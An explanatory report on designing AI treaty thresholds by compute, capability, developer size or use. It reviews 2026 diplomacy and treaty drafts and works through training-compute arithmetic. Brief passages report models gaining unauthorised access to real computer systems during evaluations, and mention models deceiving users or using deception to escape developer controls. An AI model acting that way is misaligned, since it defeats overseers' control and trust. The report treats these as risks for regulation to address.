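# Scaling AI treaty obligations to compute, model capability or developer size

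## How a treaty can set duties by activity instead of by country

A treaty on advanced AI would bind its member states under international law to control how companies and public bodies build the most capable AI models. For instance, states might require these developers to report what they train, test it for dangerous abilities, or stay below some limit. No treaty in force in late 2026 uses a technical criterion to trigger such duties. The closest examples are draft treaties that cap the computing power used in a training run, domestic laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and older treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material, which tie duties to quantities and activities.

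An AI treaty can set duties by country, giving each country or class of country its own obligations. It can also set duties by activity, such as training a very large model, or by type of actor, such as a company above a certain revenue, and apply them to anyone who fits the description in any member country. A duty tied to an activity or actor usually needs a threshold, a stated value of some measure above which the duty applies.

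### From treaty to state to developer

Treaties apply to companies indirectly. A country bound by a treaty, called a state party, is responsible to the other parties for carrying it out. It normally does so by passing a law or relying on an existing one, and that law binds the developer, meaning the company, institute or public body that trains a model.

Suppose a treaty requires each state party to make every developer under its jurisdiction notify a national authority before a training run above a stated amount of computing, and to send a summary of each notice to an international secretariat. A government that signs the treaty expresses support, but the full obligation begins only once the country has ratified it (the formal act of consent, often after a vote in parliament) and enough other countries have done the same for the treaty to enter into force. Until then, a signatory has a weaker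 duty. As the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

The national legislature then settles what the article left open: which agency receives the notice, how far ahead of the run it is due, what it must contain, who may inspect the developer's records, and how large the fine is. The developer's lawyers work from that statute and may never read the treaty. Its engineers estimate how much computing the planned run will need, and the company files a notice if the estimate exceeds the figure in the statute. If it fails to file, it has broken national law and the agency can fine it, but the treaty's secretariat cannot act against it directly. If the state never passed the statute, or passed it and doesn't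 enforce it, the state is in breach of the treaty, and the other members have to take the matter up with its government.

Parts of this sequence are already visible around the one AI treaty that states have concluded, a Council of Europe convention on human rights. When North Macedonia signed it, the government announced an analysis before ratification and a process to align national law with the convention, as Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports. The European Union could rely on existing rules, and a declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database records its view that various EU laws may contribute to implementing the convention. The last step, from law to company, is easiest to see in the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models must document technical details for regulators, maintain a copyright policy and publish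 a summary of their training content, and fines for non-compliance are a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*.

If a treaty's trigger is only "large" training runs, the thirty legislatures that implement it will write thirty definitions of "large", and a developer can train where the definition is most lenient. An exact figure avoids this, but all thirty countries may have to amend their statutes once it goes out of date.

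### Duties by status and duties by activity

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set duties according to a country's status. It set binding emission limits for the industrialised countries listed in an annex, but none for other countries, including China and India. Within about a decade, China had become the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, but it still had no binding limit under the Protocol.

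MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, sets duties by activity. Every ship of 400 gross tonnage or more that sails under the flag of a state party, and every oil tanker of 150 or more, must pass periodic surveys of its equipment for preventing oil pollution. Because the rule doesn't name countries, a country's inspection work grows with its merchant fleet without any renegotiation, and a country with no ships has almost none.

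An AI treaty that set duties by country would in practice name the United States and China. The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, meaning the ability to build the most capable models of the day. Naming two countries makes it clear who is bound without measuring anything, and it keeps the number of negotiating parties small. But it has the same weakness as Kyoto. If a strong developer emerges in a third country or moves to one, the fixed list will not cover it.

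If a developer moves its training to another country, a duty set by activity still applies, provided that the new host is a party to the treaty. Every member can also accept the same text, which is easier to defend at home than a special burden. But as long as the largest training runs are concentrated in two countries, a high threshold puts most of the work on those two, much as a list of countries would. Unlike with a list, they are assured that anyone who catches up will carry the same duty. In exchange, the parties have to measure what developers do and check each other's measurements, which a list would not require.

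### Training and the three measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers in many small steps until the model's outputs on example data come close to what the developer wants. The first large training run usually uses an enormous amount of text and other data. Any later training is called post-training. Examples include fine-tuning, which is a shorter run on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters toward attempts that score well. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers much of the stronger model's ability with less computing.

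Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second.) Laws and draft treaties write the totals as powers of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of these chips would need about twelve days at full speed, which real runs do not reach. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, so a treaty can require notice early enough for the run to be prevented. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Post-training can add abilities with little additional compute, and distillation can produce a capable model from a run too small to reach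 any compute threshold.

A capability threshold applies a duty to any model that testers can show has a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. This comes closest to what governments are worried about, and it covers a distilled model as readily as one that took a year of computing. But nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, so a duty to report before training cannot depend on a test result. The parties would also have to agree on the test, who runs it and how hard testers must try before they may conclude that an ability is absent.

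A developer-size threshold applies to the organisation and may use its revenue, spending or number of users. It serves mainly to spare university groups and young companies the paperwork that a large corporation can absorb. Auditors already certify revenue, but size is only loosely related to risk. A bank with enormous revenue may train only a modest model for its own use, while a government laboratory with no revenue could train a high-risk one.

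Thresholds based on compute, capability and developer size therefore cover different developers. For example, a ten-person company with little revenue might use little compute to distil a leading model into a small one that can plan cyberattacks. Only a capability threshold would cover that company.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which North Macedonia signed, also covers democracy and the rule of law and is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It had 18 signatories by 9 December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists signatures by Armenia and Albania in 2026. Ratification has been far slower. The convention needs five ratifications to enter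 into force, including at least three from Council member states. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late September, Portfolio reported that no one else had ratified it and that it was not in force, so it still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026) had claimed in May that Spain had ratified, but Portfolio's account is better evidence because it is based on the Council's own ratification table.

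According to El Español's paraphrase, the convention requires each country to adopt legislative measures in proportion to the severity of the possible harms. It sets no threshold, so each party decides what counts as severe and what measures follow. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed this flexibility because it lets states fit the measures to their own legal systems, Meta.mk reported. That may be sensible for protecting rights across very different legal systems. But if a treaty used the same approach for reporting training runs, a developer could not tell from the treaty whether it had to report.

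On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement demands that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also demands that UN member states explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

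So the signatories chose capability over compute or size, but specified no ability, test or figure. The consequence of crossing the threshold is mild and applies to states, whose governments would meet. The sentence does not oblige developers to stop or report. The Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no UN agency and leaves the technical thresholds to later negotiation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it in similar terms.

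Twenty-two leaders signed, from the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and neither did India, as the columnist in The Indian Express notes. At the UN Security Council that month, according to the same column, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Days later President Trump presented a voluntary accord in which technology companies promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight. An opinion writer's paraphrase is weak evidence of a government's position, though the US government's conduct since then is consistent with it.

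On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, for a declaration known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Copies of the text list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and notes that the list was still being updated. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, gives the same count. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. The three extra states may have joined within a day. But Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists participants separately from signatories,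 and its participants plus France are the nine states on the Dutch list, so the Dutch page may have recorded who attended. Six is therefore the safer count of signatory states, and five of those six had already signed the September Call.

The Paris declaration added companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Developers of frontier models promise to disclose capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. A treaty could also assign duties by actor in this way. However, the declaration does not define a frontier model, so each company can judge whether a given model falls under its promise. Stanciuc reports that there are no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, finds the text toothless. Libnanews (2026) found neither a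 timetable nor sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué. Published copies also differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the urgent areas on which participants agreed, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence.

Google, Meta and China did not sign in Paris. Neither did the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The United States has preferred to deal with China directly. In September the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release,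 and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a session, since press accounts of the summit describe only the leaders' meeting. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had previously insisted that regulation would hold back American companies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments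 would negotiate them or how they would apply. An agreement between two governments settles which countries carry the duties, but the negotiators would still have to decide which models and training runs the guardrails cover.

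## Choosing what the duty attaches to: a model, a company, a computing cluster or a use

Drafters must decide what a treaty's threshold will measure before they can set a number. For advanced AI, a duty can attach to a model, the company that develops it, the cluster of linked chips that trains it, or the way someone later uses the model.

Any such rule has a trigger, which determines who must comply, and a duty, which is what they must do. The trigger and the duty can apply to different things. For example, one very large training run could oblige a company to vet its staff and guard all its research, including work unrelated to that run.

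### What each object catches and misses

A model-based rule might require a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute to test it for dangerous abilities and file the results before release. California, New York and Illinois already define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A model-based rule treats a small laboratory and a large corporation alike if both exceed the compute threshold. It misses risks that don't come from a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or the combined effect of many small models working together.

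A company-based rule might cover every developer that spends more than a stated sum on AI research each year. These companies would report at fixed intervals on their training, security and internal use of models. Because the rule applies whatever kind of model a developer builds, legislators need not predict what the next kind will look like. The rule would not cover developers that spend less, however dangerous their models.

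A cluster-based rule binds whoever operates the chips. An operator with more than a stated number of advanced chips might have to register the site, record which customers use it and report any job above a stated size. Developers often rent clusters from cloud companies, so the regulator can compare the operator's account of a run with the developer's. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers, and that reporting is simpler to administer because a few providers dominate. But a cluster rule misses models that need little compute, and a developer might split a large run among several operators to keep each part below the reporting threshold.

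A use-based rule binds whoever applies the model, such as a bank that screens loan applications or an army that selects targets. The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, is use-based because it applies whatever model the armed forces use. Such a rule can cover harm from models of any age or size, but it misses harm that occurs before anyone uses the model.

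### The argument for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American law on frontier AI should mainly target large developers rather than particular models or uses. By the paper's count, five to ten US firms produce frontier AI, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

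Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning before each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Using more inference compute, the computing that a finished model does to answer questions, also reliably improves performance on many tasks, but it doesn't count towards a training total.

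This objection depends partly on how Ball and Ramakrishnan define "training compute", which they restrict in a note to compute used before reinforcement learning and other post-training. A rule that also counted post-training would capture a developer's shift to reinforcement learning, but it would still leave out compute used for inference.

A trigger that names a dangerous ability directly would not need the proxy, but they object that it would give a developer a reason not to look for the ability, since the law would apply only to developers that had found it. They want regulation to produce evidence about abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure well, so they don't want a law that applies only once that evidence exists.

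Some risks depend little on the properties of any one model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it and trains its own model, or an employee may sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A company may also have two models that are each tolerable alone, such as one that is highly skilled at acting autonomously but lacks secret information about pathogens, and a weaker one that has that information. Rules written for each model separately would not address the danger of combining them.

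One argument for attaching the duty to the company draws on financial regulation. American law regulates drugs product by product, because what a drugmaker does after shipping a drug rarely makes that drug riskier. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. On this argument, a widely used AI service is more like a bank, because it faces new attacks all the time and needs continuous monitoring.

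Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or accept either measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models. It also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts focus on a handful of firms.

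Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would presumably fall under such a rule, suggested a similar figure on the same day. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) gives about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending as an example of a threshold, for a framework that could apply internationally as well as in the United States. Under a later proposal (Anthropic, 2026), a developer would be covered if it exceeded a compute threshold and either met a revenue test or spent $1 billion on research.

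Ball and Ramakrishnan say that some meaningful transparency is warranted, but otherwise leave the duties open. A light law would require a company to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities that have plausibly emerged. A stricter one could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. Their strictest example is the regime for nuclear power plants, with site licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

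Regular company-wide reports, such as a report every six months on everything a company trains, stores or deploys, also avoid a drafting problem. Developers modify their models constantly, so a law that requires a disclosure for each new model has to define when a modified model counts as new.

### The argument for starting from the model

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are "at present" preferable to thresholds based on the developer. They say the special risks come from the models themselves, whose creators vary considerably. A threshold should therefore be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and they think compute best meets these criteria. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published their comments, which carry a disclaimer that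 they do not represent the Institute's views.

Arnold and Bernardo also respond to the argument from o1. They agree that longer reasoning improves results, but say that for any fixed amount of inference compute, the model with more training compute tends to perform better. This is a general tendency, so there can be exceptions like o1-mini. They accept that distillation is a real obstacle and recommend using compute together with capability tests.

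*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cautions against generic thresholds based on characteristics of the developer. Its example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly influential model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by head count.

A research-spending trigger ignores head count and would not cover a large bank that trains only a modest model, but it would still leave a gap for small teams. The California report concludes that a compute threshold, if used at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial filter for deciding whom to examine more closely, rather than as the sole test. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

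The two sides are closer than they first appear, since Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept, as a sensible intermediate step, a statute that imposes company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. The two sides still disagree about how long training compute will keep predicting what a model can do. If that link weakens, a compute trigger will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, while a spending trigger will at least still cover the companies most likely to build them.

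### The argument for regulating only uses

Advocates of rules on uses alone, as Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise them, want developers to be free to experiment without licences or technical standards. They argue that the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison, so the law should respond only once someone does something harmful. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) makes the related complaint that people debate AI as a single thing to govern, when it is a system of layers that respond differently to different interventions, and that this lets any risk justify sweeping oversight. That is a good reason to choose carefully what a duty attaches to, but it does not show that the duty should always attach to uses.

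Rules on uses may also burden more people than rules on developers. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system materially affected someone's access to jobs, banking or similar opportunities. Because the bill counted small decisions that lead to a larger one, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading a small firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Better drafting could have avoided that result, so the bill shows only that such rules can spread this far. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation.

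The more serious difficulty with attaching the duty to a use is timing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for acting before use, with intervention during development, at deployment and afterwards. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely available, and that the abilities can spread quickly to others. Users are also badly placed to detect a model that has learned in training to deceive them.

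Many supporters of frontier rules would keep separate rules on uses. Maldonado notes that frontier statutes address mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, while laws against discrimination and misuse of data apply to how people use a system. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, proposes compute-based requirements for frontier developers to complement rules on uses. A treaty on catastrophic risk could also prohibit particular uses, but could not rely on those prohibitions alone.

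### Three difficult cases

Suppose a company has trained a model and uses it only internally, for its own research. A duty to test before release never takes effect, because there is no release. A duty that begins with training applies only to that model, not to the people and other systems around it. The computing cluster's operator could report the training run but would not know what the model has done since, and if the company owns the cluster, there is no independent operator to ask. A rule on uses helps only if it names the use and treats the developer as a user. Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that such a rule could cover a developer that secretly trades on financial markets with its own model.

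A company-based rule best handles risks that arise while a developer is testing a model or using it internally. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover such activity by requiring developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover substantially riskier models used only inside the company, and to protect their systems against insiders as well as outside attackers.

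A small team can also build a capable model, as the ten-person company does by distilling a leading one. A $1 billion spending trigger deliberately excludes such teams. A compute trigger or a cluster rule would cover a small team that trains a very large model on rented chips, but not one that relies on distillation. A rule on uses would apply only once somebody used the model in a cyberattack.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading companies. They suggest a separate company-based regime if the relevant developers are few, and heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack. In a note, they also accept that the law could cover a developer of any size whose system clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, provided that legislators draft this trigger cautiously. That exception would close much of the gap, but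 it would require measuring abilities, which their main trigger was meant to avoid.

The last case concerns a model's weights, the file of parameters that a developer can publish for anyone to download, run and retrain. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them. A rule that applies to the company can govern its decision to publish but has little effect on what others do with the model afterwards. A duty to test the model has the same limit, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models may warrant a lower compute threshold for some requirements. A cluster operator might notice a customer retraining the model at large scale, but not someone running it on a few machines at home.

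Once an open model is published, the only rules that can still apply are those on using or possessing it, which bind whoever holds a copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider strict rules like these conceivable if dangerous abilities have spread widely, but they fear the harm to personal liberty and doubt the rules would work without intensive coordination between governments. A treaty could provide some of that coordination, but national police would still have to find the copies. The most important duties for open models therefore have to apply before publication.

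### What changes when the rule is a treaty

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote for American legislators, who can rely on American auditors and courts. A state party has neither in another party's territory. It has to confirm that a foreign developer is below the threshold, or that the foreign government is enforcing the duty, without simply taking that government's word.

Research spending is hard to check from abroad. Someone has to decide which salaries and chips count as frontier research, and under the sample statute this depends partly on the aim of the work. Private companies may publish no accounts, and a military laboratory's budget may be secret. A billion dollars also buys more research where wages are lower or the state pays for the electricity. A developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably expect evasion to be obvious among so few firms, and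 American courts have several ways to treat subsidiaries as one enterprise, but those remedies do not automatically work when the subsidiaries are in different countries.

A large cluster is easier to find because it occupies a building, draws a great deal of power and contains specialised chips. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators can follow which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources they need, and can roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. But inspectors would need the operator's records to learn what a cluster is running, since the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals for chips that could verify claims about how much compute a developer has used, but note that the industry has no standard for measuring and reporting it.

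Outside checks matter because a rule can fail if the regulated party alone decides whether it is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* illustrates this danger with an example from New York. The temptation to avoid coverage is stronger under a treaty, because a government may want its own developer to stay outside the rule.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its plan on large training runs. It combines national compute-based rules with international institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that governments know of the frontier runs in participating states and can be assured that those runs are safe and secure. Access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. Pistillo and colleagues point out that developers can use clusters remotely, so operators could move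 them to countries with laxer rules. Restricting access to chips would help because a country outside the treaty would find it harder to equip such clusters.

Because outsiders need to be able to check compliance, clusters and large training runs are a better basis for duties than company accounts, although they cover less. Caputo sees growing evidence that progress through ever larger initial training runs is ending, which would make the size of a run less informative. One advantage of a spending trigger is that the figure should need fewer changes, since parties amend treaties slowly. A reasonable compromise is to let a large training run trigger the duties, use clusters to verify the run, and apply many of the duties to the whole company. Small teams and published weights would still need separate provisions.

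Each duty's purpose should determine what it mainly attaches to. Incident reporting, for example, belongs mainly with the company. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would give developers 15 days to report events such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls. Either can happen before the model is released, and often only the company would know about it.

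| Purpose of the duty | Object that suits it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Company | Incidents can involve staff, several models or internal use, with no release |
| Testing before release | Model | Testers need a particular model to examine, and its weights may later become public |
| Security | Company, with separate duties for the cluster's operator | Thieves can target research secrets and staff as well as the machines that hold the weights |
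| Ban on training above a limit | Training run, checked at the cluster | Other states need evidence of the run while there is still time to stop it |
| Ban on a particular application | Use | The prohibition should hold whichever model someone uses |

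## Setting a training-compute threshold

If large training runs trigger a treaty's duties, its drafters must decide how much compute counts as large. Domestic laws that use training compute set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Most treaty drafts set lower thresholds, and some would ban runs that are below all of these domestic thresholds.

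### Why drafters choose compute

Nobody can yet calculate the chance that an advanced model will cause a catastrophe. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that AI lacks the long record of known failures that aviation regulators can work from. The paper, which proposes a worldwide pause, settles for compute as an indirect measure of risk because regulators can quantify compute early.

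*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case in more detail. A developer can estimate compute before a run and has its own reasons to do so carefully, since a leading run can occupy tens of thousands of chips.

Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assume that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. The estimates exclude staff and all the experiments before the final run. A high threshold therefore spares most universities and small companies, with no need for a separate exemption, at least until computing gets cheaper.

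The most important reason for using compute is that it correlates with what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's loss (its error in predicting data) falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm. But each of these links is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, an ability can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

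They still prefer compute to the alternatives, partly because it is hard to manipulate. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model, but it might be able to adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. Cloud companies that already count chip-hours for billing can also confirm a customer's total without seeing the model's design or data, which matters if the customer's government fears that inspectors will steal secrets.

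### Estimating a run

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the compute of the main training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule counts only the parameters in use.

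Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, needs about six times as much:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's price, the computing would cost a little over $4 million for the smaller run and about $27 million for the larger.

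A treaty that banned training above 10^24 would prohibit both runs. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so the developer of the larger model would have to notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, while the presumption that triggers those duties would not apply to the smaller model. Neither would count as a frontier model in California, where the threshold is 10^26, because even the larger run would need about 2.6 times as much compute to reach it.

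Drafters can also use the rule in reverse to see what a limit would allow. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer using 15 trillion tokens could train a model of up to about 11 billion parameters. To train a 70-billion-parameter model, it would have to cut the data to about 2.4 trillion tokens.

The rule is precise enough to separate runs that differ by a factor of ten, but not to classify a run near the threshold. The smaller example would cross 10^25 if other computing added about 60 percent to the total, so its status could depend on what the treaty counts as part of a run.

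### The figures in treaty drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would prohibit civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so a company that already had a model above this threshold would have to stop running it. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security and outside audits. Miotti describes both thresholds as imperfect proxies and provides for a yearly review, but neither the introduction nor the articles that set the figures explain why he chose them.

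Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a compute threshold but don't specify a figure. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would set and revise the number and decide how to count compute. Above the threshold, these institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. Development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the state would have to make sure it paused.

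Leaving the threshold to experts avoids writing a guess into a treaty. But a government would have to ratify without knowing how many of its companies the treaty covered, and the institutes would need a way to settle disagreements among themselves.

The most fully explained thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

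*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a version of the treaty text with the same figures. Before a run in the monitored band, the state would send an international agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, a period it could extend repeatedly. The agency could also request copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Its council could allow larger runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need further study.

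MIRI's plan, unlike Miotti's, would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training because a developer could otherwise add almost 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to an existing frontier model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the first large run. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would allow ordinary fine-tuning and prohibit only much heavier post-training.

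In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. The thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposal to 10^27 FLOP in two plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Regulation of training above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
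| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | No figure; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A figure that AI safety institutes would set |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

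In proposals that Miotti wrote or co-wrote, the training-compute threshold for a ban rose a thousandfold between 2023 and 2025. Nobody had measured how much compute is dangerous in that time, so such thresholds probably depend heavily on judgment and on the plan's other controls. *A Narrow Path*, for instance, would also ban computing clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second. A cluster at that limit would take more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would constrain most developers before the training-compute threshold did.

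### MIRI's reasons

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's staff say they want the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but models can be tested only after training, when a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. They concede that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence.

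Scaling laws are not enough to set the threshold because they predict loss, which would still have to be linked to an ability that matters, such as doing AI research without human help. They also assume that training methods and data quality stay fixed, but both have been improving quickly.

Because of this uncertainty, MIRI sets the ban below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned training either one. MIRI's staff compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver ought to brake. The comparison supports stopping early, but it doesn't show that 10^24 is a better threshold than 10^25. They say the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so the gap between those models and 10^24 is a deliberate safety margin.

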